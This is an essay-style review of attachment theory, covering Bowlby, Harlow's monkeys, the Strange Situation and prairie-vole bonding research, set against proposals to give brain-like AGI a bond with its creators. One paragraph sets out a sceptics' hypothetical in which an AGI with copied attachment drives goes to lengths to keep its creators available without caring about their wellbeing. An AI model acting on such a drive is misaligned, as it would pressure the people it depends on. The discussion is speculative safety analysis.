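# Attachment theory and whether an AGI could form a secure bond with its creators

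## What attachment is, and why it has been proposed for AGI

Attachment theory is a psychological theory of why young children form close ties to particular people and how those ties shape them. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed it over some forty years, beginning in 1950 at the Tavistock Clinic in London. They used "attachment" to mean a lasting tie to a particular figure, usually a parent, whom the child seeks for comfort under threat and uses as a base for exploring. Most of the research deals with human infants, though some of the most revealing early experiments used monkeys. More recently, the theory has entered discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical kind of AI that could learn and do more or less anything a person can. Some writers have proposed that an AGI that learns by the same principles as the brain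 could bond with its developers as a child bonds with a parent, and take its values from that bond.

### Bowlby's problem

When Bowlby started out, most psychologists thought babies came to love their mothers through basic drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Because the mother was repeatedly present when these drives eased, the baby learned to value her, much as it might value any signal that food was coming. The American psychologist Harry Harlow objected in *The Nature of Love* (1958) that learned drives of this kind fade fairly quickly in the laboratory once the food stops, whereas affection for a mother lasts for life and spreads to other people. The drive theory also implies that children who need only food and safety should thrive with anyone who supplies them. Davies and Troy (2020), in *Child Development*, a textbook for practitioners, credit attachment theory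 with showing that children also need a consistent relationship with one particular person.

As a young volunteer at a residential school, Bowlby knew an isolated, affectionless adolescent who had never had a stable mother figure, and an anxious child who followed him everywhere. Later, at a London clinic, he compared 44 juvenile thieves with a matched control group. Long separations from the mother, or long periods without maternal care, were much more common among the thieves, especially those he had diagnosed as affectionless. *An Ethological Approach to Personality Development* (Ainsworth and Bowlby, 1991) explains that he then chose to study separation because separations were documented, whereas nobody at the time kept adequate records of disturbed family life.

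The study of thieves started with children who stole and looked back at their earlier lives. This is a weak design because whatever broke up a family might also have led to the stealing. James Robertson, a social worker on Bowlby's team, gathered better evidence by watching young children during separations in three institutions and, where he could, at home before and after. The children protested, then despaired, and then, especially if the separation lasted more than about a week, became detached, as if their mothers had stopped mattering. Once they were home, it became clear that the tie had survived but had become anxious. The team also followed up 66 schoolchildren who had spent time in a tuberculosis sanatorium between the ages of one and four. Very few had regained a secure tie to their mothers, but few had remained affectionless.

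A sick child in a strange hospital ward may be upset by more than its mother's absence, and in 1953 Ainsworth and Bowlby published a monograph on the many variables that influence the effects of separation. Even so, being fed did not settle the children. Bowlby had trained in psychoanalysis but could find no explanation there. He found one in ethology, the study of how animals behave in their natural surroundings. Konrad Lorenz had described imprinting, in which birds that can walk soon after hatching fix on a mother and follow her. Feeding played no part in forming this bond, and the birds' distress when they lost their mother looked to Bowlby strikingly like the children's. Evolutionary biology suggested that the bond might serve as protection. Bowlby took its mechanism from control theory, the engineering study of systems that use feedback to hold something near a target, as a thermostat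 does with temperature.

### Harlow's monkeys

The resemblance between birds and children was only suggestive. Settling the matter required separating feeding from contact, which nobody could do with human babies, so Harlow did it with rhesus monkeys. His laboratory had been taking infant monkeys from their mothers within hours of birth and bottle-feeding them, and he noticed that they clung to the gauze diapers on the cage floor and threw tantrums when staff removed the diapers for cleaning.

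Harlow built two heated artificial mothers, one of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth and the other of wire mesh. Eight newborn monkeys had access to both, but four got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire one. Both groups favoured the cloth mother throughout 165 days of testing, whereas if feeding made the bond, each infant should have favoured the mother that fed it. The infants fed by the wire mother also went to her less as they grew older, the opposite of what a learned association with food would produce. Two control groups, each with only one kind of mother, drank the same amount and gained the same weight, so the wire mother fed infants as well as the cloth one did.

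Harlow frightened the infant monkeys to test whether the cloth mother gave them more than something soft to touch. *Love in Infant Monkeys* (Harlow, 1959) describes a mechanical teddy bear that beat a drum as it advanced on them. They overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them. Harlow also put four of the eight into an unfamiliar room, three minutes at a time, with objects that young monkeys like to handle. When the cloth mother was there, they clung to her at first, but after a few sessions they began making short trips to examine the objects, returning to her in between. Without her they crouched, rocked and screamed, and Harlow's score for emotional upset was twice as high. The room always contained a cloth diaper, which the monkeys clutched, but it did not calm them.

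Two of Harlow's lesser-known results bear more closely on what an attachment is. Four control infants raised without an artificial mother got no relief from the cloth one in the strange room, and were if anything slightly more upset with her there. An infant therefore needed a history with that figure, not just a soft object, to be comforted. The other result concerns the first four infants, which Harlow separated from their cloth mothers at about five and a half months. In later tests he put the mother in the middle of the room under a clear plastic box. The monkeys were frustrated at first, but they soon used the box as a base for exploring and were nearly as calm as when they could touch her.

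These are tiny samples of another species, and the sessions with the box came months into a long series of tests. The experiments are also odd support for a theory of relationships, because the cloth mother never did anything, even when an infant cried. An infant monkey will evidently bond with an unresponsive object if it feels right and is there from the start. This suggests that the inborn part of the mechanism relies on rather crude cues, and that these cues can be faked.

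### What switches the system on and off

Bowlby (1969), in *Attachment and Loss*, described attachment as a motivational system that makes an infant seek its attachment figure when it is alarmed, tired, ill or separated. It is one of several behavioural systems, alongside those for feeding, exploring and fear. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, list Bowlby's triggers as fatigue, illness, pain, hunger, alarm, unfamiliar surroundings, and the figure's own unavailability or failure to respond, and note that the list is not exhaustive.

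Once the system is activated, the infant can close the gap in two ways. Signals such as crying, calling and raising the arms bring the mother to the child, while crawling, following and clinging bring the child to the mother or keep it there. At first the infant simply signals, and someone may or may not respond. In the last months of the first year, approaching and following usually become what Bowlby called goal-corrected: the child keeps adjusting its behavior to the remaining distance, changing course if the mother moves. Once it can conceive of things it cannot see, it looks for her in her usual places. Bowlby mentions children left without usable limbs by thalidomide who reached their mothers by rolling. His main reason for describing a control system rather than a bundle of reflexes is that the goal stays fixed while the means vary.

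The more strongly the attachment system is activated, the more it takes to switch it off. When a child is only a little uneasy, the sight or sound of its mother may be enough. Stopping full-blown crying usually takes close bodily contact, and Bowlby held that after very strong activation only a specific figure, usually the mother, can switch the system off completely. This is how he explained why the system keeps running even when a kind stranger feeds a child and keeps it safe. On this account, a child feels separation anxiety when its figure's absence has activated the system and nothing within reach will switch it off. Fright differs in that it makes a child flee from something, but it also activates attachment, so a frightened child runs from what scared it and towards its attachment figure. If the system goes unsatisfied for long or often, the child may grow angry with its mother and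 later seem indifferent to her. Bowlby warned that observers can mistake this indifference for healthy independence.

Unlike attachment behavior, exploring takes the child away from its mother, and children tend to do it when the attachment system is not strongly activated.

In 1969, Bowlby took the goal of the attachment system to be physical nearness. In his second volume, in 1973, he refined it to having access to a figure who is emotionally available and responsive. The standard reading today, as Khan and Blagrove note, is felt security, meaning that the system settles when the child feels safe. The revision was needed because distance predicts distress poorly. Harlow's monkeys were calm beside a mother they could not touch. Babies whom Ainsworth judged secure protested less often than insecure ones when their mothers left the room at home, apparently because they had come to expect that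 a mother out of sight was still available. An observer can measure nearness directly but has to infer felt security from behaviour. That inference will be harder with a machine, because its builders can give it the behaviour directly.

### How an infant settles on someone

Attachment develops in stages after birth. Simply Psychology's *Stages of Attachment Identified by John Bowlby And Schaffer & Emerson (1964)* gives a timetable for Bowlby's stages, in which an infant does not discriminate between caregivers for about the first six weeks, then increasingly prefers familiar people until about seven months. After that, the baby shows clear attachment by protesting when its attachment figure leaves and turning to that figure for reassurance. From about age two, according to Simply Psychology's *Stages of Attachment*, language and a better understanding of why people leave and come back make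 the relationship more reciprocal. Bowlby called this last stage a goal-corrected partnership because the child can now take some account of what the parent is trying to do. The exact ages vary from child to child.

The psychologists Rudolph Schaffer and Peggy Emerson studied whom babies become attached to by visiting 60 babies at home in Glasgow every month and looking for distress at separation. According to tutor2u's *Stages of Attachment Identified by Schaffer*, a set of teaching notes, babies were most likely to form attachments to people who were sensitive to their signals, and these were not always the people who spent the most time with them. By ten months most of the babies had several attachments, to fathers, siblings and other relatives as well as mothers. According to notes on LessonUp, the mother was the main figure for only about half of the babies.

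Students' notes give little reliable detail, but Khan and Blagrove, working from the original study, also report its central finding that the figure an infant selected was not reliably the one who did most of the routine care. They conclude that time spent with an infant is not a proxy for whom the infant selects. Protest at separation is incomplete evidence of attachment, though, because it shows whom a baby misses, which is not quite the same as whom it explores from, and the babies who protest most at home are often the less secure ones. The Glasgow study still establishes that hours of care do not by themselves determine whom an infant becomes attached to. A developer who had spent ten thousand hours with an AGI therefore could not assume that it had become attached to him.

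### Secure base and safe haven

Ainsworth supplied the other half of the theory, largely by observing families at home. She had trained in Toronto under William Blatz, who held that children can bear the insecurity that comes with learning only if they have a parent to retreat to. In 1954 she moved to Uganda, where she and an interpreter visited 28 unweaned babies and their mothers in villages near Kampala every two weeks for nine months. The babies were more active than the psychoanalysis of the day had led her to expect. They went after their mothers when they were hurt or alarmed, or when the mother moved away, and they took the initiative even in feeding.

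Two ways in which babies used their mothers stood out, and both now have technical names. The mother was a secure base from which a baby could explore, trusting that help was available. She was also a safe haven to which it returned for comfort when distressed. A crawling baby may show both within a minute when it sets off across a room, is frightened by a dog, hurries back to her, calms down and sets off again. Harlow's monkeys behaved much like this in the strange room.

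Some of the Ugandan babies cried little unless their mother was absent or about to leave, and others cried a lot even when she was there. A few seemed not to be attached at all. Ainsworth first linked this to their mothers leaving them alone for long periods, but later thought they might have been late in forming an attachment, because they were the youngest in her sample. She considered her scales for rating the mothers crude, but the three that separated the mothers of secure babies from the rest all reflected how accessible and responsive the mother was.

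Ainsworth then repeated the work more carefully in Baltimore. Starting in 1963, she and her assistants visited 15 families, and later another 11, every three weeks from the baby's third week to its fifty-fourth. Each visit lasted about four hours, for a total of some 72 hours with each mother and baby. At the end of the first year, they brought each pair into the laboratory for a 20-minute procedure called the Strange Situation. Babies whose mothers had answered crying promptly and fairly consistently in the early months cried relatively little by their first birthday and were securely attached. The total time a mother spent holding her baby mattered less than whether she picked it up when it wanted her to, and how she held it. Secure babies were easily comforted and content to be put down again, often turning straight to exploring. Ainsworth took this as evidence that prompt comfort does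 not spoil a baby.

The sample was small, with twenty-six families from one city, and the correlation doesn't show how much the baby's own temperament contributed, since an easy baby may be easier to respond to well. Ainsworth's main contribution at this stage was to make the terms precise enough for other researchers to check.

### What attachment is not

People often call any close relationship an "attachment", but Ainsworth used the term more narrowly. An affectional bond is a lasting tie to a particular, irreplaceable individual, and it need not provide any security. Old friends may have such a bond. On her formal criteria, it is an attachment only if one person looks to the other for security and comfort and uses them as a base. Khan and Blagrove cite some support for this distinction outside infancy, from studies in which adolescents separate the people they turn to for security from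 the people they merely like being with. They think robot researchers have largely ignored the distinction, reporting an "attachment" when they have measured trust, liking, or time spent with the machine.

Bowlby also distinguished attachment from dependence, an older term he considered misleading because it implies a passive, immature condition that people should outgrow. Attachment behaviour is active and protective, and he thought it was as basic to humans as eating or sex, at every age.

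The distinction that matters most for AGI is between the child's side of the relationship and the parent's. The caregiving system moves a parent to protect and comfort the young. Bowlby approached it through what he called retrieving, the behaviour that brings a straying infant back within reach. He described it in the same terms as the child's system, with triggers (the infant cries, strays too far, or seems to be in danger) and a stopping point. An alarmed mother stops only when she has the infant safely in her arms. A mother fixes on her infant within hours or days, and after that she mothers only that one. Other demands, such as housework and her other children, compete with caregiving, and a dislike of contact with the baby can block it outright.

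The attachment and caregiving systems are easy to confuse because both keep parent and child close and both protect the child. At first the mother does nearly all the work of staying close. From about six months to the third birthday the child tries hard to stay close but does it poorly, and afterwards the responsibility gradually shifts to the child. Throughout this sequence, the infant's attachment system never serves to protect the mother. A parent's tie to a baby is an affectional bond but normally not an attachment, since the parent does not look to the baby for protection. Anyone who wants an AGI to look after people wants behavior that in humans comes mainly from the caregiving system.

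### Brain-like AGI and the two claims

The proposal to use attachment in AGI assumes a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns and chooses by the same principles as the human brain. In its proponents' view, the brain has two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts nearly blank. It has a structure and rules for learning from birth, but it acquires almost all its knowledge, wants and plans from experience. The built-in part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives, which are sources of reward and distress such as hunger, pain and whatever makes human company pleasant. Its signals shape what the learning part pursues. In an AGI, a reward function would take the place of the built-in part, scoring what happens and so shaping what the system comes to want. How blank the cortex is at birth remains disputed.

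Infant attachment fits this picture fairly well. A newborn's brainstem cannot contain a description of its mother's face, but it might produce distress at being alone and relief at warm contact, and the learning part could then learn whose arrival brings the relief. This is close to the old drive theory, with contact in place of food, and Harlow's original objection applies to it too. A learned association ought to fade, but his monkeys still preferred the cloth mother half a year after he had separated them from her. An engineer would therefore need more than a reward for contact to make the bond last.

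Attachment is attractive for AI safety because nobody knows how to write human values down as a specification, and children learn them without one. Human social drives and an ordinary upbringing sometimes produce kind people, so the approach can work in at least one species. Engineers might identify the innate drives behind human sociability, build an edited version into an AGI, and raise that AGI among people. They would leave out spite and the lust for power, if these can be separated from the other drives.

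Opinions differ on what a bond with its creators would do for an AGI. The hopeful claim is that it would anchor the AGI's values, giving it a concern for people that would last even when it could do as it liked. Ainsworth's Baltimore data contain a small piece of evidence for this. Infants seemed naturally disposed to comply with the wishes of their principal attachment figure, most clearly when that figure was sensitive to their signals, and deliberate efforts to train and discipline them tended to work against compliance. But a one-year-old who stops when its mother says no does not necessarily share her values. For a bond to anchor an AGI's values, compliance would have to grow into concern, the concern would have to extend beyond the people who raised the AGI, and all of this would have to last after it became stronger than them.

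Sceptics claim that the bond would only make the AGI dependent. The attachment system serves the infant's own security, so a machine with a faithful copy of it would want its creators to be available and responsive, and might go to some lengths to keep them so, without caring whether they or anyone else were happy. Sceptics can point to Harlow's infant monkeys, which clung to cloth models they could not have been concerned for. The Baltimore babies are harder for them to explain, because those whose mothers had picked them up most readily were also the most willing to be put down and go exploring.

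## How an infant's security is measured: the Strange Situation

Few researchers can spend 72 hours with a family, as Ainsworth did in Baltimore, so most later studies of infant attachment use her 20-minute laboratory procedure, the Strange Situation. Claims about what secure children are like, or why they became secure, therefore depend on how much a trained observer can see in those 20 minutes.

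### Eight episodes

The procedure alarms a baby in small steps with an unfamiliar room, an unfamiliar person and the mother's absence, all triggers from Bowlby's list. The room contains two chairs and ten or twelve simple toys. In *The Strange Situation*, Waters, Vaughn and Bernard (2022) advise researchers to ask the mother beforehand whether her child owns any of the toys and to replace those, so that everything in the room is new. The caregiver is usually the mother, though fathers take part too. Most of the procedure's episodes last about three minutes. *Attachment and autism spectrum conditions*, a paper on the psychologist Mary Main's coding notes, lists them in order.

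| Episode | Who is in the room | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mother and baby | They enter the room |
| 2 | Mother and baby | The baby gets used to the room and explores |
| 3 | Mother, baby and stranger | The stranger comes in and gradually approaches the baby |
| 4 | Stranger and baby | The mother has left (first separation) |
| 5 | Mother and baby | The mother returns and the stranger leaves (first reunion) |
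| 6 | Baby alone | The mother has left again (second separation) |
| 7 | Stranger and baby | The stranger returns and responds to what the baby seems to need |
| 8 | Mother and baby | The mother returns and the stranger leaves (second reunion) |

The researchers end a separation early if the baby cries continuously for 30 seconds or the mother asks them to. About half of all babies cry during at least one separation, but coders give this rather little weight and focus mainly on the two reunions. They rate each reunion on four seven-point scales for seeking closeness, holding on to contact, resisting the mother and avoiding her. The early episodes show how the baby plays when nothing is wrong, so that coders can tell later whether it has recovered.

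The emphasis on reunion follows from Bowlby's account of the attachment system. Crying at separation shows that the system is active, but only the reunion shows whether the mother can deactivate it. A baby who doesn't cry while she is gone may be confident that she will return or may be hiding distress. These two babies usually behave quite differently in the first 15 to 30 seconds after she opens the door.

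Scoring is slow, skilled work. A baby who looks up when its mother returns but does not greet her gets the same avoidance score as one who greets her and then tries to leave the room. Coders replay short stretches of video to check details such as whether the mother spoke before or after the baby looked at her. They still disagree fairly often. In *Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous-unemotional traits*, a second coder independently classified 53 recordings and matched the first on 81 per cent of them. The figure in *Early Parenting and Infant–Parent Attachment* was 77 per cent. Both studies used four categories, and in each the coders disagreed on roughly one baby in five.

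### Three babies at reunion

A typical secure baby protests when its mother leaves. When she returns, it goes to her, climbs up, clings until it is calm, and then goes back to the toys. Some secure babies hardly cry and are content with a warm greeting and a brief cuddle. Coders do not require every step, but they expect the baby to keep moving towards comfort and then play.

An avoidant baby seems barely to notice the separation. When its mother comes back, it looks away or keeps handling the toys, often without much interest in them. This seemed to contradict Bowlby's theory, which predicted protest. Ainsworth suspected that the calm hid distress, and Duschinsky (2015), in *The Emergence of the Disorganized/Disoriented (D) Attachment Classification, 1979–1982*, reports that later studies of heart rate supported her. She concluded that these babies had learned that showing distress would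 get them rebuffed. At home, where there was less to be afraid of, they were far from calm. When Main, Ainsworth's former doctoral student, and a colleague reanalysed the Baltimore home records, they found that these babies became visibly tense when their mothers rebuffed them. One girl grimaced, laughed emptily and kicked her feet.

A resistant baby is often upset before its mother leaves. When she returns, it reaches up to her, squirms to get down before it has calmed, then cries to be picked up again. It may slap away a toy she offers. Neither she nor the toys can settle it, and it seems to doubt that she is available even when she is in the room.

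Main proposed that avoidant and resistant babies are both staying as close to their mothers as they can. If a mother tends to push a needy baby away, hiding the need keeps the baby near her. If she responds only some of the time, making a lot of noise may hold her attention. The evidence for distinguishing avoidant from resistant babies is weaker than the evidence for distinguishing secure from insecure ones. At home, avoidant and resistant babies look much alike, since both use their mothers as a base inconsistently and not very effectively. Waters and colleagues point out that attachment theory never predicted two kinds of insecurity. They suggest that the two patterns may reflect general coping style, which shows in the laboratory because an insecure baby under stress has no reliable routine for getting comfort.

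### How common each pattern is

*The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (Madigan et al., 2023) pooled 285 studies covering 20,720 parent-child pairs. It found that 51.6 per cent of the children were secure, 14.7 per cent avoidant, 10.2 per cent resistant and 23.5 per cent disorganized, the label for children who show contradictory, frozen or fearful behaviour towards the caregiver. The distribution was the same for mothers and fathers, for boys and girls, and across the ages studied.

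These averages come from a very mixed collection, including families that researchers chose because they were in difficulty. Opie, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *Practitioner Review*, put the rate of disorganized attachment below 20 per cent among young children and their caregivers. A coder who classifies a child as disorganized also records which of Ainsworth's three patterns fits best, so some of these children would have counted as secure in her original system. The claim that half of all children are insecure therefore partly reflects how researchers define the categories.

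Madigan and colleagues found higher proportions of avoidant and disorganized attachment in families with social and economic disadvantages. Disorganized attachment was also more common among children who had a parent with a mental illness, had suffered maltreatment, or had been adopted from foster or institutional care.

The mix of classifications also differs between countries. *Cross-cultural Patterns of Attachment* (van IJzendoorn and Kroonenberg, 1988) compared almost 2,000 classifications from eight countries. According to a school's revision notes, *Attachment*, resistant babies outnumbered avoidant ones in Japan and Israel, and China had the lowest share of secure babies, at 50 per cent. Madigan and colleagues analysed about ten times as many cases and still found that North American samples differed from those elsewhere, particularly in Asia, South America and the Middle East, including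 Israel. They also found that avoidant attachment had become less common over the decades.

### What makes a baby secure

In the Baltimore study, an infant's security seemed to depend on the mother's sensitivity, meaning her habit of noticing the baby's signals, reading them correctly and responding promptly and appropriately. Among the 23 pairs with both measures, sensitivity at home and security in the laboratory had a correlation of 0.78, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Correlations that high between two different measures of behaviour are rare in psychology.

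Nobody has reproduced the Baltimore correlation between a mother's sensitivity and her infant's security. In *Sensitivity and Attachment*, De Wolff and van IJzendoorn (1997) gathered 66 studies with 4,176 mothers and infants, excluding the Baltimore study because the hypothesis came from it. The correlation was 0.22 across the 30 studies that measured sensitivity. Ainsworth's supporters argued that later studies had watched mothers too briefly or had measured something other than sensitivity, but the 16 studies that used her own rating scale averaged 0.24, and longer observation made no significant difference. De Wolff and van IJzendoorn also thought the Baltimore correlation was suspiciously high. Corrected for measurement error, it rises to 0.85, which makes the two measures look more like versions of the same measure than like cause and effect.

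De Wolff and van IJzendoorn illustrated the size of the 0.24 correlation between maternal sensitivity and infant security by supposing that half of all mothers are sensitive and half of all babies secure. In that case, 62 per cent of sensitive mothers would have secure babies, compared with 38 per cent of the others. This effect is larger than the measured effect of some widely used heart drugs, but more than a third of the babies of sensitive mothers would still be insecure. The correlation was only 0.15 in lower-class samples, against 0.27 in middle-class ones, so sensitivity seems to matter less in families under more strain.

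Other aspects of a mother's behaviour predicted security about as well as sensitivity did. Her warmth towards the baby and how much she stimulated it each correlated with security at 0.18. Mutual, well-timed interaction had a somewhat stronger correlation, though in only a handful of small studies. Two simpler measures were weaker predictors. The speed or frequency of her responses, regardless of whether they suited the baby, correlated with security at 0.10, and physical contact at 0.09, much as Ainsworth's observations of holding would suggest.

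The doubt about temperament in the Baltimore result applies to all these correlations, and mother and baby might also share a calm disposition through their genes. Trials that train parents are the best way to address this, since random assignment should even out such differences between the trained families and the rest. By 1997, pooled trials of short programmes aimed at sensitivity showed a medium-sized gain of about half a standard deviation. Opie and colleagues describe a newer programme, Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up, in which a coach visits a family ten times and comments on the parent's behaviour as it happens, at least once a minute. In randomized trials, the parents became more sensitive than parents who received a different programme, and their children were more often secure and less often disorganized. The other programme that Opie and colleagues rate as strongly supported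 uses video feedback. In *Improving parenting, child attachment, and externalizing behaviors*, van IJzendoorn pooled its first 25 randomized trials, with more than 2,000 parents and caregivers.

These trials provide strong evidence that parenting affects security, but weaker evidence about which aspects of parenting are responsible. For example, the coaches in Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up also try to stop parents frightening their children, which could account for some of the gain.

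Twin studies estimate how much of the ordinary variation in security between babies comes from their genes. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if genes mattered a great deal, identical twins would match in security much more often than fraternal twins. In infancy, the genetic share has generally been small. Researchers divide the remainder into shared environment, which makes twins alike, and nonshared environment, which makes them different. A mother's general warmth would count as shared, and her finding one twin easier to read than the other would count as nonshared. Coding mistakes also count as nonshared, because an error about one twin makes the pair look less alike. Since coders disagree about one baby in five, the nonshared part is bound to look bigger than it is. De Wolff and van IJzendoorn still thought the real nonshared influences deserved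 more study, because sensitivity leaves so much variation unexplained.

### Testing the measure

Ainsworth did not consider the 20-minute procedure conclusive for any individual baby. Everett Waters, who helped her write up the Baltimore study, and his co-authors argue that a baby who uses its mother skilfully as a base at home is secure, whatever it did in the laboratory. They compare laboratory behaviour to a red spot on the retina, which may alert a doctor to diabetes although diabetes is not an eye disease. The procedure's validity therefore depends on how well it predicts behaviour at home. It predicted this in Baltimore and again in 1990, when researchers used the Attachment Q-Set. In this method, an observer watches a child for about two hours and then sorts 90 descriptions of behaviour by how well they fit the child.

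In 1974 the psychologists John Masters and Henry Wellman reviewed studies that had counted behaviours such as looking at or touching the mother, and concluded that attachment behaviour was not stable over months, days or even minutes. Waters (1978) then observed 50 infants at 12 and 18 months and scored the same recordings both by counting behaviours and by using Ainsworth's scales and categories. The counts were as unstable as Masters and Wellman had said, but the scales and categories showed significant stability. A baby who cries one day and smiles the next may be using its mother as a base on both days, which a simple count misses.

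The stability of attachment security is statistically significant but low. In pooled studies that classified the same children twice in early childhood, the correlation between security at the two ages is about 0.28, and the true figure may be lower because journals favour significant findings. Some of the change must be coding error, and some is presumably real. Attachment theory predicts real change, since Bowlby thought a child's expectations should shift when its care does. But a low correlation could equally mean that security is fixed and the Strange Situation measures it poorly. The parenting trials help a little to settle this, because they show that security can change when care improves.

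Researchers also disagree about whether the categories reflect real types. In 2003 the psychologists Chris Fraley and Susan Spieker analysed a large set of Strange Situation data using statistical methods designed to tell real types from arbitrary cuts in a continuum. They concluded that infants differ by degrees. On that view "secure" is a bit like "tall", a convenient word with no natural boundary, and treating everyone above a cut-off as equally secure discards information and makes real effects harder to detect. Waters and colleagues largely accept this. They defend the categories as shorthand for profiles of behaviour, useful for description and for discovering new patterns, but warn against treating them as real entities. I think that is a fair settlement, though it somewhat weakens any claim that a given percentage of children "are" avoidant.

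The psychologist Jerome Kagan raised a more basic objection, that the procedure measures temperament. On his view, a baby born fearful will cry when its mother leaves and a placid one will not, whatever their mothers are like. Waters and colleagues call the case against this decisive. About half of secure babies cry during the separations, as do a similar proportion of insecure ones, so crying does not separate the categories. At home, secure babies cry less than the others. The best evidence Waters and colleagues offer comes from studies that observed the same babies with each parent and found no significant relation between a baby's classification with its mother and its classification with its father. If the procedure measured temperament, the two should be related, because a baby has the same temperament in both sessions even though its history with each parent differs.

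The evidence against Kagan's objection about temperament is not quite decisive. Across 109 samples with more than 11,000 children, temperament was only weakly related to security overall, but its link with resistant attachment was about twice as strong. Some babies whom coders call resistant may just be hard to soothe. Temperament therefore doesn't account for which babies are secure, but it may partly explain which kind of insecurity a baby shows.

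The cultural objection has held up better. Ainsworth built the procedure around middle-class American families, and Clayton (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the rate of attachment classifications of infants*, notes the concern that it may be biased against other groups. The German psychologist Heidi Keller makes the wider criticism that attachment theory treats one Western way of raising children as the human norm. Part of the problem is that three minutes alone is a mild stress for a baby who goes to day care but possibly a severe one for a baby who has hardly ever been apart from its mother, so the same behaviour may mean different things in the two. The procedure's effect may also have changed over time within the West. In Ainsworth's full sample of 106 babies, the secure ones who clung hard at reunion outnumbered the more relaxed secure ones by about four to one, whereas today the relaxed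 group is often as large or larger. Waters and colleagues suggest that experience of day care may be one reason.

They respond to the cultural objection by saying researchers should check the procedure against home observation in each new population before interpreting the results as security. They concede that many researchers have skipped this step, and say it is hard to place much confidence in such work. Differences between countries in the worldwide figures could therefore reflect differences in security, in how frightening the procedure is, or both.

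### What "secure" means

Even when the procedure works as intended, a classification of "secure" describes a child's confidence in one person at about the time of the test. The same baby can be secure with its father and avoidant with its mother, so it makes little sense to call the baby itself secure. "Secure" also does not mean strongly attached. A resistant baby that will not let go of its mother is no more attached than a secure one that goes off to play, and an avoidant baby is attached too. The procedure cannot establish that an attachment exists, because it assumes one and grades its quality. Waters and colleagues suspect that coders would find a pattern in a baby's behaviour towards someone it had met only a few times. If so, finding a pattern in a machine's behaviour would not show that the machine had formed an attachment.

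The classification is also a poor guide to any single child. Opie and colleagues report that attachment measures produce too many false positives and false negatives even for screening families, and they advise against using them to decide individual cases, such as custody disputes. Across groups, links with later life are modest. *The Predictive Validity of the Strange Situation Procedure* (Nivison, Caldo and colleagues, 2023) cites a pooled correlation of 0.19 between the classification and getting on well with other children.

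Finally, insecure attachment is not an illness or a fault in the child. An avoidant baby may be doing the best it can with a parent who pushes it away. Security can also carry risks. In *On the risks of secure attachment in infancy*, babies who were securely attached at 14 months to a caregiver living with violence between the parents were more likely to be irritable in childhood and depressed in adolescence. This is only one study, but the result would make sense if a baby who turns readily to its caregiver is also more exposed to what happens to her.

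## The brain circuits of bonding and separation distress

The Strange Situation assesses the tie between a baby and its caregiver but not the brain processes that produce it. For the tie to form, the baby must at least recognise one person and prefer her to others, find contact with her rewarding, and suffer when she is away. A drug or a mutation sometimes disrupts one of these responses but not another, so neuroscientists can study them separately. They do most of this work on rodents because it involves altering genes, infusing drugs into the brain and recording from nerve cells. Much of it concerns bonds between adult mates rather than between infants and caregivers.

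### How a vole comes to prefer its partner

Laboratory mice and rats are poor subjects for research on preference because they don't form stable relationships and tend to seek out new company. Prairie voles, small rodents of the North American grasslands, do form lasting pairs. *But What Behavior?*, an essay on how to study natural behaviour, describes how Sue Carter, Lowell Getz and their colleagues discovered this by trapping wild voles. They repeatedly caught the same prairie voles together, but usually caught the montane voles living nearby alone.

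To study the pairs indoors, researchers developed the partner-preference test. They house a male and a female together for a few hours to a week, then let one of them roam an enclosure with its partner tethered at one end and an unfamiliar vole of the partner's sex at the other. They record how long the free animal huddles with each, typically over about three hours. A bonded vole spends most of its time with its partner, while a merely sociable one would huddle with either. Khan and Blagrove treat a preference for the partner over a matched stranger as the minimum evidence for a bond. But nothing in the test frightens the vole, so this preference doesn't show that the partner serves as a safe haven or secure base.

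For decades, oxytocin was the leading explanation of voles' preference for a partner. It is a hormone from the hypothalamus, best known for releasing milk. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* reviews the main experiments, in which female voles given oxytocin directly into the brain came to prefer a partner male to a stranger, and a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this when added. Differences between species also supported the explanation. According to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors (the proteins through which the hormone acts on cells) in the nucleus accumbens and other parts of the brain's reward circuitry than montane voles do.

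In males, the evidence pointed to vasopressin, a closely related hormone. Blocking its V1a receptors with drugs before mating prevented males from forming a partner preference and from attacking strangers. Reducing the number of these receptors in the ventral pallidum, another reward area, also impaired the preference. Dopamine, which is involved in many kinds of reward, had opposite effects depending on the receptor it acted on. *BAC-Based Sequencing of Behaviorally-Relevant Genes in the Prairie Vole* describes D2 receptors as essential for males to form a bond and D1 receptors as apparently inhibitory.

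These results suggested that oxytocin and vasopressin might attach the reward to the smell and other cues of one individual. This account is appealing because dopamine accompanies food, sex and much else, so on its own it can't explain why one particular vole becomes special. In support, Khan and Blagrove cite the finding that a vole's nucleus accumbens releases more dopamine when the vole seeks out its partner than when it behaves identically towards a new animal. Recognition also seems to need oxytocin, at least in mice. *A narrative review on oxytocin* reports that mice without the hormone fail to recognise their littermates even after repeated meetings, and that giving them oxytocin restores the ability.

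### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

Most of the vole experiments relied on drugs, which can act on more than their intended target. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to disable the receptor itself. They created three lines of prairie voles, each with a different mutation, and confirmed that a radioactive compound that normally sticks to the receptor no longer bound anywhere they looked. After seven days with a mate, males and females of all three lines huddled with their partners in preference to strangers. The result held in two versions of the test and across three laboratories. The one notable exception was that males of one line did not attack strange females significantly more than their partners.

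The mutants also spent as much time as normal voles in the nest and in contact with their pups. Mothers without the receptor raised fewer and lighter pups, probably because they released less milk, but some pups survived to weaning. Mice with the equivalent mutation lose every pup within a day of birth.

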